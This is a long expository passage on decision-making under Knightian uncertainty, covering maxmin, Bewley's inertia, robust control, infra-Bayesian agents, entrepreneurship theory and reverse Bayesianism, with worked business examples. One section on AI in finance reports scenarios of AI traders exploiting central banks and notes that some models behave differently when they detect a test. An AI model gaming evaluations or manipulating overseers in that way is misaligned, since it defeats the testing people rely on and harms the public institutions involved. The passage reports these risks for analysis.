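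A company can sometimes measure the response directly instead of relying on theory. The bank could charge different interest rates to randomly chosen groups, estimate the 4% and the 0.5 from the results, and discover that lower rates reduce defaults. The critique therefore still allows learning, but only with data on how people behave under different rules or a good theory of their behaviour. Small experiments can still mislead if the response depends on scale. A rival bank may ignore a trial with 500 customers but react when every customer gets the new rate.

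### When the other side is an AI agent

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the central bankers' annual meeting at Jackson Hole, argues that AI agents could make this kind of modelling much harder. It describes a possible future of "asymmetric understanding", in which AI agents that have learned from vast amounts of human writing can anticipate how people and central banks will act, but people can't reliably anticipate the agents.

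Brunnermeier says that the Lucas critique then "bites twice". First, AI traders adapt to an announced policy faster and more thoroughly than people do, so relations estimated from past data break down sooner. Second, economists lose their usual remedy, which is to reason about what households want. An AI agent's aims lie in learned numbers that nobody can yet translate into human concepts, and its behaviour may change with its instructions or its next round of training. Central banks could fall into traps and recognise them only afterwards. For example, traders might arrange their positions so that the bank has to rescue them. He therefore recommends simple, strict rules, because finely tuned ones offer more to exploit, and separate markets where people can keep trading if the AI-dominated ones fail.

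He presents this as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. AI could also make policies easier to test. A central bank can't rerun last year with the same households and a different interest rate, but it could run copies of an AI trader thousands of times under a proposed policy. Brunnermeier accepts that such tests are useful. They are less reliable if the agent behaves differently when it detects a test, as some models have done in experiments, or if its owner replaces it with a new version the following month.

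### Responses that nobody has listed

Lucas's households change their expectations, and Zillow's sellers decide whether to accept an offer. The modeller can list what people might do in both cases, but a business rival can do something that isn't on the list. Suppose a founder is considering whether to build a product for 2 million and has a structural model of the only competitor. The founder has correctly estimated the competitor's costs and correctly assumed that it aims to maximise profit. The model contains the first two responses in this table.

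| Competitor's response | Competitor's profit | Founder's revenue | Founder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its price | 5 million | 6 million | 4 million |
| Cut its price | 7 million | 3 million | 1 million |
| Offer a free version that advertisers pay for | 9 million | 0.5 million | −1.5 million |

The model predicts a price cut and a profit of 1 million, so the founder builds. The competitor then invents the free version, and the founder loses 1.5 million. Better data on the competitor's costs would have made the first two rows more accurate, but it would not have added the third. The founder may respond with another invention, and so on. This loop reappears in the later debate over AI as "competitive recursion".

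Machines can come up with new moves. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game where its thirty-seventh move looked like a mistake to expert commentators. But the rules of Go, like those of chess, fix every legal move, and no such rules limit what a competitor can sell, whom it can charge or which companies it can join forces with. An AI system might well suggest the free version to the founder, which would make the list longer and more useful, but neither could know that the list was complete.

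The economist Roman Frydman and a co-author have built a theory, the Knight-Muth hypothesis, around changes of this kind. John Muth proposed in 1961 that economists should treat people's expectations as consistent with the predictions of the economist's own model. *Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty*, an introduction by the co-author, objects that the usual models built on Muth's idea assume an economy that either stays the same or switches between known states with known probabilities. Real economies also change in ways that don't repeat, and nobody can objectively know beforehand, even as a probability, when such a change will come or what it will do. Frydman and his co-author apply Muth's principle instead to models that include unforeseeable change, so rational people in them no longer know the true probabilities.

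Frydman and his co-author accept that people can still forecast such changes and that many regularities persist, since economic models would otherwise be useless. They also give a reason to expect distribution shift. Profit-seekers keep looking for new ways to use their resources, and what they find changes the economy. The founder's competitor invented the free version because it paid better than anything the founder had listed. Learned rules should therefore be least reliable where rivals have the most to gain from doing something new.

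This is a reason to distrust a forecast, but it doesn't indicate how large a change will be or when it will come. It also doesn't show that the founder should have stayed out of the market, since most competitors may never think of a free version. If the company has no debts and its owners add nothing to the 2 million they put in, a rival's invention can't cost them more than that.

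## 1986 onwards: Decision rules for unknown probabilities

A founder who doesn't trust any forecast still has to decide whether to build. Savage knew that people often can't settle on a single probability. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, an online textbook chapter, quotes him telling the philosopher Karl Popper in 1957 that he would adopt any good mathematical model of vagueness and indecision, "but I despair of finding one". In 1986 economists circulated two such models. Both use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and a computer can apply either model.

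Suppose the founder has an idea for another product, which costs 2 million to build and brings in 5 million if it succeeds. The founder cares only about expected profit and thinks that the chance of success, p, lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7, but can't say more than that. The expected profit in millions is

5p − 2

The expected profit is −1 million at the bottom of the range, zero at p = 0.4, and 1.5 million at the top. A Bayesian who treated every value in the range as equally likely would use the average, 0.45, expect a profit of 0.25 million, and build.

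### Bewley: stay put unless every distribution agrees

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he first circulated in 1986, dropped Savage's assumption that a person can compare any two acts. In his theory, a set Π of probability distributions describes the person's beliefs, and

X is better than Y if E_π[u(X)] > E_π[u(Y)] for every π in Π

Bewley added an assumption he called inertia, that a person leaves the status quo only for something better in this sense. Building is better than doing nothing at p = 0.7 but not at p = 0.2, so the founder can't rank the two and, under inertia, does nothing.

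Under this rule, the choice depends on the starting point. Suppose the founder had inherited the finished product, worth 5p, or between 1 and 3.5 million. An offer of 2 million is neither clearly better nor clearly worse, so the founder keeps the product. The same person would pay at most 1 million to buy it and accept no less than 3.5 million to sell it. Bewley thought that such gaps might explain why many kinds of insurance don't exist. They might also explain why people who disagree so rarely bet against each other, since they would bet only if one person's lowest probability for an event were above the other's highest.

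He also interpreted Knight's entrepreneurs as people with smaller sets of distributions. Someone whose range is 0.45 to 0.6 expects a profit of at least 0.25 million and builds. That person may be well informed or overconfident, and the theory doesn't distinguish between the two. Bewley admitted that it was perhaps unfair to attach Knight's name to the theory, because it isn't clear what Knight had in mind.

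### Gilboa and Schmeidler: judge each act by its worst expected result

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, kept the assumption that a person can compare any two acts. They weakened a different axiom, independence, which plays the role of Savage's sure-thing principle in their framework. Independence means that someone who prefers f to g also prefers a mixture of f and any third act h to the same mixture of g and h. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when h has the same result in every state. They also assumed that someone who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. With the other usual axioms, they proved that such a person ranks acts by

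V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], over all P in a set C

This is the maxmin rule. Building is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the founder doesn't build. Unlike Bewley's founder, a founder using this rule who had inherited the product would sell it for 2 million, because its lowest expected value is 1 million.

Hedging is the reason for weakening the independence axiom. Suppose a second investment also costs 2 million and brings in 5 million only if the founder's product would have failed. Its expected profit is 3 − 5p, which is −0.5 at worst, so the founder rejects it too. But a half share in each investment earns 0.5 million whatever happens. Independence rules out accepting this package, because someone who prefers doing nothing to building would also have to prefer a half share in the second investment alone to half shares in both, even though the half share alone is worth −0.25 million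 at worst. The weaker axiom still holds because it covers only mixing with a fixed sum of money, which hedges nothing.

Bewley's founder would also accept the package, since it makes money under every distribution. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000) compares the two theories for central bankers and notes that Bewley's gives no guidance when several alternatives beat the status quo. The maxmin rule always ranks such alternatives, and it predicts the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, which Bewley's theory leaves undetermined.

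### Robust control

The American economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent borrowed their approach from engineers, who design controllers that keep working when the model behind them is slightly wrong. The decision-maker starts with one baseline model and imagines an opponent who distorts it to do as much harm as possible. The opponent multiplies the baseline probability of each outcome by a number m, which must average 1 so that the probabilities still add up to 100%. Larger distortions cost the opponent more. The price is θ times the relative entropy, E[m log m], which measures how far the distorted distribution is from the baseline. An action with utility u is then worth

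min over m of E[m·u] + θ·E[m log m], with E[m] = 1

To solve this, attach a multiplier λ to the constraint and set the derivative for each outcome to zero:

u + θ(log m + 1) + λ = 0

So m is proportional to e^(−u/θ), and the constraint fixes the scale:

m* = e^(−u/θ) / E[e^(−u/θ)]

The opponent makes bad outcomes more likely and good ones less likely. Taking logarithms gives θ log m* = −u − θ log E[e^(−u/θ)]. When this goes back into the original expression, the two terms in u cancel, leaving

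−θ log E[exp(−u/θ)]

Suppose the founder's baseline chance of success is 45%. With θ = 20, the opponent lowers this to 39%, and building is worth 0.10 million. With θ = 10, the chance falls to 33% and building is worth −0.05 million. Building is worthwhile only if θ is above about 12.1. As θ grows very large, the value of building approaches the ordinary expected profit of 0.25 million, while a θ close to zero lets the opponent make failure almost certain.

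Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, proposed setting θ by asking how easily data would expose the opponent. Imagine a statistician who sees a record of past cases and has to guess whether the baseline or the distorted model produced it. The detection-error probability is the average chance of a wrong guess. At 50% the two models are indistinguishable, and near 0% the data would already have ruled one of them out, so there is little reason to fear it. If the founder guards against any distortion with a detection-error probability of at least 10%, the number of past cases determines θ:

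| Comparable past ventures | Opponent can lower the 45% chance to | θ | Value of building (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 2.7 | −0.70 |
| 100 | 33% | 9.5 | −0.07 |
| 1,000 | 41% | 31 | +0.15 |

The founder builds only in the last case. The 10% cut-off is still a choice, but it is easier to discuss than a bare value of θ.

In their 2023 article *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent separate two kinds of doubt that can be confused when a single θ represents both. A founder may not know how much weight to give each of several models of the market, and may also suspect that every model is somewhat wrong. Hansen and Sargent show how to guard against either doubt or both.

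### Into machine learning

Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same idea to fitting a rule. Ordinary training picks the rule with the lowest average loss on past cases. The robust version picks the rule that solves

min over rules of max over Q in U of E_Q[loss]

where U contains every distribution within some chosen distance of the training data. Suppose 90% of an insurer's records come from rural drivers and 10% from city drivers. One rule is wrong on 5% of rural cases and 40% of city cases, and another is wrong on 10% and 15%. The first has the lower average error, 8.5% against 10.5%. If the share of city drivers could rise to 30%, the first rule's error could reach 15.5% and the second's only 11.5%, so the robust method picks the second. This protects the insurer against the covariate shift that an app might cause, provided that U is large enough to include it.

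For decisions made in sequence, researchers often use a Markov decision process, in which each action brings a reward r and leads to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published robust versions. An opponent picks the least favourable transition probabilities from a set at each step:

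V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of ( r(s, a) + γ·E_P[V(s′)] )

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A computer can solve this by working backwards from the last period.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory introduced in 2020 by Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, combines both kinds of uncertainty. An infra-Bayesian agent averages over the possibilities it can assign probabilities to and guards against the worst of those it can't. The May 2026 paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents the first working version and tests it. In the slot machine test, where the odds change before every play, each Bayesian comparison agent began certain of one extreme combination of odds, and those certain of the wrong combination picked the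 arm with the worse guarantee. But the paper acknowledges that a Bayesian who treated all the allowed odds as equally likely would have chosen the same arm as the infra-Bayesian agent, so the test mainly shows the harm a badly chosen prior can do.

A second test gives the agents something to learn. One arm pays 1 with 70% probability and the other with 30%, and the agents don't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The Bayesian agents in the table assign a probability to being in a risky world and always choose the arm with the higher expected payment, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign that probability. Regret here is measured against someone who knows the true world.

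| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Bayesian agents that explored by Thompson sampling (acting on a random draw from their beliefs) did almost as badly with the wrong prior. Even with the right prior, their median regret in the mostly risky worlds was 28.8, three times that of the infra-Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agents in the table, which don't use Thompson sampling, did worse than the infra-Bayesian agent only when they were badly wrong about the danger. The infra-Bayesian agent's protection against danger increased its regret in the mostly safe worlds. The better arm in those worlds yields 0.4 more per play, so a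 regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times.

The paper also tests a case in which someone else responds to the agent's policy, as Lucas's households do. An open box holds $1, and a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only the closed box. The agent correctly leaves the dollar whenever the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, but it knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy beforehand, so it has nothing to learn.

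These are small demonstrations. The software handles only a finite number of outcomes and a few hypotheses, and it can't yet plan over several steps. The guaranteed bound on its regret also grows in proportion to the number of plays.

### Too much caution

A choice under the maxmin rule depends only on the least favourable distribution. If the founder's product would bring in 9.9 million instead of 5 million, the expected profit would lie between −0.02 and 4.93 million, and the founder still wouldn't build.

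Sunstein discusses a stricter rule, maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best, however unlikely that outcome is. Under this rule, the founder would never risk 2 million on anything that could fail. Sunstein understands the appeal of eliminating the worst case when nobody can assign probabilities, but he warns of serious problems if doing so is very costly, gives up large benefits or possible "miracles", or creates uncertain risks of its own. A regulator who bans a promising drug because it might have a terrible side effect could run into all of these problems.

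Other rules for the same set of distributions are less cautious. In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz suggested taking a weighted average of the best and worst results. The founder would then build if the best case gets a weight above 40%. Minimax regret, a rule in Savage's book, compares the largest mistake each choice could turn out to be. Building could be worse than doing nothing by up to 1 million on average, and doing nothing could be worse than building by up to 1.5 million, so under this rule the founder should build. Maxmin and minimax regret lead to opposite decisions from the same range of probabilities, and the founder needs some further reason to prefer one of them.

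### Changing plans halfway

A maxmin decision-maker may make a plan and then abandon it for no good reason. Suppose a founder must choose between a simple and an advanced version of a product. There is a one-third chance that customers want only the simple version. Otherwise they want only the advanced version or will buy whichever one is offered, and the founder has no idea how likely each of these is. The advanced version then sells with a probability of two thirds, and the simple one with a probability between one third and one. The founder plans the advanced version because its lowest possible chance of selling is higher.

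A survey then shows that customers are choosy and want only one of the two versions. The chance that they want the simple version is now between one third and one, and the chance that they want the advanced one is between zero and two thirds. The founder switches to the simple version. But the original plan only mattered if customers were choosy, so the founder had no reason to change it after the survey.

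In a robust Markov decision process, the opponent chooses afresh at each step, which keeps plans and later choices consistent. In this example, however, the opponent could then combine choosy customers with no demand for the advanced version, even though the founder knows that the chance of customers wanting only the simple version is just one third. The founder would therefore choose the simple version from the start, with a guaranteed chance of selling of one third instead of two thirds.

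Infra-Bayesian agents avoid the switch in another way. When evidence rules out a possibility, they still add the value their plan would have had in that case. If e was the chance that customers would buy either version, the advanced version still scores e + (2/3 − e), or two thirds, and the simple one scores e + 1/3, which is one third at worst. The founder therefore keeps to the plan, but only by giving weight to a possibility they know is false.

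Inertia solves a different problem in Bewley's theory. A founder who moved freely between options they couldn't rank might buy the finished product for 2 million, sell it for 1.9 million, and then repeat both trades. With inertia, the founder never pays more than 1 million or sells for less than 3.5 million, so nobody can exploit them this way.

### Who chooses the set?

Under maxmin, the founder's decision depends only on the lowest probability in the range. The founder stays out if it is 0.39 and builds if it is 0.41. Someone who can't justify a single probability may find it just as hard to justify two exact limits for a range.

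Statistics can supply limits when there are comparable cases. In *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference*, Bewley suggested using confidence regions to define the set. If nine of twenty comparable ventures succeeded, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 68%, close to the founder's range. With 90 successes in 200, it runs from 38% to 52%, and the founder still doesn't build. But the bottom of the 80% interval is just above 40%, so a founder who uses that interval builds.

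*Randomized Optimal Control Problem via Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty* (Li, Fei and Fei, 2025) uses a simpler method for an agent that knows only that the volatility of its environment lies between two limits. The method divides past data into batches, calculates the variance of each, and uses the smallest and largest to set the limits. This works if future volatility stays within those limits, but not if a market becomes more volatile than in any earlier batch.

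Both methods also need someone to decide which past cases are comparable, which was Knight's original difficulty. But they make the choice visible, and a critic can check whether a reasonable change in the limits would reverse the decision.

### Never acting and never learning

Someone who acts only on strong evidence, and gets evidence only by acting, may never start. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) simulates agents that have 500 turns to try any of ten projects or keep a status quo worth zero. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote both this forum essay and its simulations. About half the projects are harmful. One agent acts only when a project looks better than zero under every prior in its set, and it never acted in 300 runs. This was certain from the start, because some of its priors put the average project at −1.5 and it could get no data without acting.

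An agent that had the same set of priors but picked at random among options it couldn't rank earned about 670, and an ordinary Bayesian earned about 661, an insignificant difference. In this setting, having a set of probabilities barely affected earnings, and all the losses came from defaulting to the status quo.

The random picker's mistakes were worth making because it had hundreds of turns left to profit from what it learned. In another of the simulations, agents make one choice and never see the result, and a best guess does no better than a coin toss. A third model lies between the two. Entering an unfamiliar field costs 50 if the field is bad and raises income from 1 to 2 per period if it is good. With 100 periods to go, entering is worthwhile if the chance of a good field is above 34%. With 250 periods the threshold is 17%, so someone who puts the chance between 20% and 70% should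 enter whichever probability in that range is correct.

The essay criticises Anthony DiGiovanni's work on the long-run effects of altruism. DiGiovanni replied that nobody knows how many periods there are, and that he had never recommended inaction as a default. His first point matters less to a founder, who at least knows how long the money will last.

The founder can often avoid the trap by comparing whole plans. Suppose a trial costs 100,000 and gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the product would succeed or fail. If the founder runs the trial and builds only after a good result, the expected profit in millions is

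0.8p × 3 − 0.2(1 − p) × 2 − 0.1 = 2.8p − 0.5

This lies between 0.06 and 1.46, so the plan beats doing nothing under every distribution. Both Bewley's rule and maxmin favour the trial, although neither favours building straight away. After a good result, the chance of success is between 50% and 90%, and the founder builds under either rule. The case for the trial depends on knowing how accurate it is, and a less accurate one might not be worth its cost in the worst case.

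### Outcomes outside the set

A set of distributions represents thin data well, because the range can narrow as comparable cases arrive. It also works for a changing process if someone knows how far the process can change, as with the slot machine. But it doesn't help with open outcomes. Every distribution in the founder's set divides 100% between success and failure. Suppose the product leaks its customers' private data and a court awards them 10 million. The founder's worst expected result of −1 million didn't account for this, because a lawsuit wasn't on the list of outcomes.

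Robust control has the same gap. The imagined opponent can only multiply baseline probabilities by m, so an outcome with a baseline probability of zero stays at zero. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* uses "unknown unknowns" as another name for Knightian uncertainty, but the sets of distributions it studies also cover a fixed list of outcomes. Researchers often build these sets from the predictions of several trained models. Disagreement between the models may show that data is sparse, but it won't reveal the possibility of lawsuits if none of the models has a category for them.

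Adding an entry for "anything else" doesn't solve the maxmin rule's problem with unlisted outcomes. If there is no limit to how bad the unlisted outcome could be, every action, including doing nothing, has an unlimited worst expected loss, so the rule can't rank them. If the founder sets a limit, the decision may depend mostly on that invented number.

One version of Bewley's theory does cover surprises, in the form of new options that the person had given a probability of zero. When such an option appears, they keep to their existing plan unless a new plan is better under every distribution. Bewley thought that even powerful computers couldn't plan a whole life in advance, because "the limiting factor is imagination, not computational capacity". His rule applies only after the surprise, when the person needs a new set of distributions that covers it, and he takes that set as given.

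## 2000 onwards: Are business opportunities found or made?

Bewley thought that imagination limits planning more than computing power does. Since about 2000, management researchers have debated a related question, whether business opportunities exist before anyone notices them. If they do, finding them is a search problem, and more data and computing power should help. If entrepreneurs create opportunities by acting, past data may contain no sign of them.

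### Price gaps and imagined futures

In the 1970s the economist Israel Kirzner described entrepreneurs as people who are alert to gaps that others have missed. Suppose a coffee machine sells for 300 in one town and 400 in another, and moving it costs 40. Anyone who notices can make 60. A program with the price lists of 50 towns can compare every pair of towns for 10,000 goods, about 12 million comparisons, in seconds. A trader who buys and sells at the same moment faces no uncertainty, but if delivery takes a month, the trader has to guess next month's price.

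The German-born economist Ludwig Lachmann, an admirer of Shackle, held that people cannot know the future but can imagine it, and that different people imagine different futures. Klein (2008) similarly argues that people imagine opportunities rather than discover or create them, because nobody can be certain of an action's result when they decide to take it. That uncertainty doesn't establish his conclusion. An oil company can't be certain what lies under a field before it drills, but any oil it finds was already there.

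### Climbing mountains or building them

In 2000 Scott Shane and Sankaran Venkataraman proposed that entrepreneurship research should study how people discover, evaluate and exploit opportunities. Murphy (2011) quotes their premise, "to have entrepreneurship, you must first have opportunities", and notes that most studies assume it.

*Discovery and Creation* (Alvarez and Barney, 2007) compares two theories of where business opportunities come from. In discovery theory, an outside change such as a new technology or law opens a gap in a market, and the gap is there for anyone to find, just as Mount Everest was there before anyone climbed it. In creation theory, entrepreneurs make the opportunity themselves. They try something, watch how customers respond, change their beliefs and try again, often several times. Alvarez and Barney say that the word "search" has little or no meaning in creation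 theory.

The theories recommend different behaviour:

| Decision | If the opportunity already exists | If action creates it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Write a complete business plan early | Keep the plan loose until the opportunity takes shape |
| Choosing | Estimate outcomes and probabilities, and compare alternatives | Take small steps and limit the possible loss |
| Hiring | Recruit specialists widely | Recruit flexible people from existing contacts |
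| Finance | Banks and venture capital | Savings, friends and family |

Alvarez and Barney accept that nobody can settle the debate by looking back at a particular business, because both descriptions will always fit. For example, the messaging company Slack began by making an online game, which it closed in 2012 because too few people played. It then sold the chat tool its staff had built for their own use. A discovery theorist can say that offices already needed such a tool, while a creation theorist can say that the tool existed only because the company had tried to make a game. Slack's investors were venture capitalists who stayed when it changed course, which doesn't fit the last row of the table well.

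Alvarez and Barney also link each theory to one side of Knight's distinction. They say that discoverers face risk, because they can in principle collect information about an existing opportunity, and that creators face uncertainty, because nobody can measure an opportunity that doesn't exist yet. But whether an opportunity exists is a separate question from whether anyone can estimate its chance of success. Insurers estimate the number of next year's house fires well, although those fires haven't happened yet, and demand that already exists may be impossible to measure before launch if no comparable product has ever been on sale. Such estimates depend on comparable cases and on a list of possible results, as they did for Knight's manufacturer.

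Discovery theory has to explain why only some people notice an opportunity that is open to everyone, and it usually does so by saying that entrepreneurs differ from other people. According to Alvarez and Barney, two decades of research found little convincing evidence of this except in how entrepreneurs think. Entrepreneurs tend to be overconfident and to generalise from small samples, but they may have developed those habits by running a business. A rule trained to pick promising founders from the traits of successful ones could therefore be relying on traits that result from success.

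### Starting from what is in the kitchen

Saras Sarasvathy gave a detailed account of how people act without a forecast. She asked 27 experienced entrepreneurs to think aloud while they worked on the problems of an imaginary company, and in 2001 she named the approach she found "effectuation". She compares it to a cook who looks in the cupboards and decides what to make from what is there, rather than choosing a menu and then buying the ingredients. An effectual entrepreneur starts with their own skills, knowledge and contacts, finds partners willing to commit something, and lets the aim change as those partners join.

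Such an entrepreneur decides how much they can afford to lose instead of estimating the return. A founder who can spare 100,000 might run twenty trials at 5,000 each. This approach allows more risk than the maxmin rule, which rejects any trial whose worst expected result is a loss. But a limit on losses doesn't help the founder choose between two trials that cost the same, and it would also permit buying a lottery ticket, so at some point the founder has to judge the possible gains.

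Creation theory is therefore a problem for rules fitted only to past data, but less of one for machines that act. A program can easily keep to a spending limit, launch a small trial and record the response. But each response may suggest a product that wasn't on the program's original list, so the program needs some way to extend that list. Language models can propose additions, and AI agents now choose their own business ideas. A trial can also be crucial in Shackle's sense, since rivals may learn from it.

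In 2016, Stratos Ramoglou and Eric Tsang proposed a middle position, that an opportunity is a real but unactualised tendency of the market to reward a new product. Just as sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in water, customers may be disposed to buy a product before anyone makes it. On this view, a skilful founder can still fail because they were wrong to think customers had that disposition. Machines could look for signs of it, such as complaints or home-made substitutes, but only a sale confirms it.

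### Searching the blanks

If ideas for new products come from things people already know, a computer can list candidates. Sinclair-Desgagné (2023), in *Mining for Unknown Unknowns*, suggests a method that needs only a spreadsheet. The rows are known objects, the columns are known attributes, and a cross marks each attribute an object has. The blanks are the combinations to investigate. In 2000, a table might have had a cross for hotels under "strangers pay to sleep there" and one for spare rooms under "part of someone's home". Strangers didn't usually pay to sleep in spare rooms, so that cell would have been blank. Filling it roughly describes the business that Airbnb later entered.

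Sinclair-Desgagné proves that any new link between a known object and a known attribute must be among the blanks in a table of objects and attributes. This is true almost by definition, and the practical obstacle is the number of blanks. A table with 1,000 objects and 1,000 attributes, where each object has 50 attributes, has 950,000 blanks before anyone combines them. The method also can't name an object or attribute that isn't in the table. Sinclair-Desgagné says it remains to be seen whether the method will be fruitful in practice.

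### The wheel argument

John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, think that some inventions cannot be listed in advance as possibilities. In *Coronavirus* (Kay, 2020), an extract from their book *Radical Uncertainty*, they write: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." Nobody could describe the event before it happened, and afterwards it was no longer uncertain, so they conclude that asking for its probability makes no sense at either time. The philosopher Karl Popper had used a similar argument against the idea that history can be predicted. As McDonough summarises it, human development depends on the growth of knowledge, and predicting new knowledge would require already having it.

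The argument works only if describing an invention is the same as inventing it. This may be nearly true of the wheel, but it is false of the aeroplane, which people described and drew for centuries before one flew. Kay and King quote the physicist Lord Kelvin saying in the 1890s that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in flight other than ballooning. Kelvin was wrong, but he understood the idea and had a firm opinion about whether it would work.

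Their other example, the black swan, is even weaker. They say Europeans could not have imagined seeing one in Australia, but the Roman poet Juvenal had already used a black swan as an image of something extremely rare. Someone in 1780 could have bet on whether every swan in Australia was white, and a later visitor could have settled the bet.

People can also describe an event by what it achieves without knowing how. In 1890 a carriage maker could have asked how likely it was that some better means of road transport would appear within twenty years. Suppose a new factory costs 1 million and earns 100,000 a year for twenty years, but only for five years if something better arrives. If q is the chance of that, the expected profit in millions, ignoring interest, is

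(1 − q) × 1 − q × 0.5 = 1 − 1.5q

The factory is worth building if q is below two thirds, and the owner can apply this rule without knowing what a car is. But the 0.5 million loss assumes that better transport makes carriage factories useless. Early car makers needed bodies for their cars, and some carriage makers did well by building them. So the loose description can be enough to estimate a probability but still leave the payoff uncertain. It is even less useful to a would-be inventor, who needs to know what to build.

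Forecasters also assign probabilities to loosely described events. Chivers (2020), in *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty*, cites a forecast of Bolivia's presidential election that named four candidates and gave 3% to "Someone else or another outcome". He adds that whether 3% was enough is an empirical question. Kay and King also describe an event loosely when they write that we must expect an epidemic from a virus that doesn't yet exist. They refuse to give such events a probability, but a government deciding how many masks to store has to treat an epidemic as more or less likely.

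The wheel is also an extreme case by Kay and King's own account. They place most decisions between events with known probabilities and events nobody can imagine.

### When the list grows

Suppose someone does think of a new outcome. Ordinary Bayesian learning can't say what to do next, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2013, offer a rule for this situation. If the new outcome gets probability δ, every old one shrinks in the same proportion:

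new probability = (1 − δ) × old probability

An insurer that has just thought of ransomware would revise its beliefs about the cause of the next business interruption claim like this:

| Cause | Before | After, if δ = 10% | After, if δ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| Flood | 30% | 27% | 18% |
| Strike | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Ransomware | Not listed | 10% | 40% |

Fire remains five thirds as likely as flood throughout. The name comes from running Bayes' rule backwards. If the insurer later learned that the next claim was not for ransomware, applying Bayes' rule to either of the last two columns would give the probabilities in the "before" column.

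The ratios follow from an assumption about choices. If two bets pay the same in every newly discovered case, the discovery shouldn't change which one a person prefers. Suppose one bet gives a 30% chance of winning 1,000 if the cause is fire, and another gives a 50% chance of the same prize if the cause is flood. Before the discovery, both offer a 15% chance of winning, so the insurer is indifferent. Neither pays anything for ransomware, so the insurer must still be indifferent afterwards. That requires

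0.3 × P(fire) = 0.5 × P(flood)

which keeps the ratio at 5 to 3.

Karni and Vierø treat a new action differently from a new outcome. They define a state as a list of the outcomes that each available action would lead to. With five actions and three possible outcomes, there are 3⁵ = 243 states. A fourth outcome adds new states, for a total of 1,024. A sixth action splits each of the 243 states into three, one for each outcome the new action might have, and the probabilities of the three add up to that of the original state. A founder who thinks of a new product can therefore keep all their beliefs about existing products, but the theory doesn't determine how likely the new one is to succeed.

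Karni and Vierø's theory doesn't determine δ for a new outcome either. They reply that Savage's theory doesn't determine a person's starting probabilities, so theirs is no worse. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it gives little help with a decision. Suppose a founder puts the chance of success at 12% and should build if it is above 10%. Then the founder realises that a large company might give away a similar product, which would make success impossible. If δ is the probability of that happening, the chance of success is now 12% × (1 − δ), so the founder should build if δ is below about 17% and stay out if it is higher.

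Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show how an added assumption of independence helps assign probabilities after a discovery. Suppose a founder thinks a planned device has a 40% chance of selling, and then discovers that a separate app could leak customers' data, with a probability of 10%. If the two are independent, the chance of a leak and a successful device is 4%, and the other combinations can be calculated in the same way, but someone still has to supply the 10%. If both products store data with the same supplier, the founder also needs to know how closely the results are linked.

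Keeping the ratios fixed can also be a mistake. If a large company might enter the market, the market may be bigger than the founder thought, which makes "too few customers" less likely relative to "big success". A defender can treat this change as ordinary learning that follows the discovery. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the model to discoveries that rule out some of the old states. There is little behavioural evidence for the theory. Chakravarty and colleagues cite one experiment whose results fit it. They also cite a critique by Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi, who found that after a new outcome appears, the theory makes no distinctive prediction about choices among the actions people can actually take.

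### A price for "none of the above"

In the original model, people believe at every stage that their list is complete, however often it has grown before. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, drop that assumption and add an outcome meaning "none of the above". People can bet on this outcome if they can already describe the prize and someone can settle the bet afterwards. This is a formal answer to the wheel argument, because a person can give a probability to a surprise without saying what it is. That probability can fall as discoveries leave less unknown, as it did when explorers charted the Earth, or rise when a discovery such as the structure of DNA raises new questions.

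The model also gives the unknown outcome a utility, low for people who fear surprises and high for those who welcome them. This number describes an attitude and contains no information about the surprise, but a founder can work out how much it matters. Suppose the product costs 2 million and brings in 20 million if it succeeds. The chance of success is 12%, the chance of ordinary failure is 78%, and the remaining 10% is for anything unlisted, which would be worth u million on average. The expected profit in millions is

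0.12 × 18 − 0.78 × 2 + 0.10 × u = 0.6 + 0.1u

Building is worthwhile unless the unlisted outcomes would lose more than 6 million on average. A founder who owns a limited company and has put in only the 2 million can't lose that much. Even if every unlisted outcome lost the whole 2 million, building would still be worthwhile as long as their total probability was below 25% and the ratio of success to ordinary failure stayed the same.

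A cap on losses replaces an unlimited list of unknown outcomes with one unknown probability, which is a much easier problem. But the cap protects only the owner. If the product leaks customers' data and the company can't fully compensate them, the customers bear the rest of the loss.

### Too many ideas

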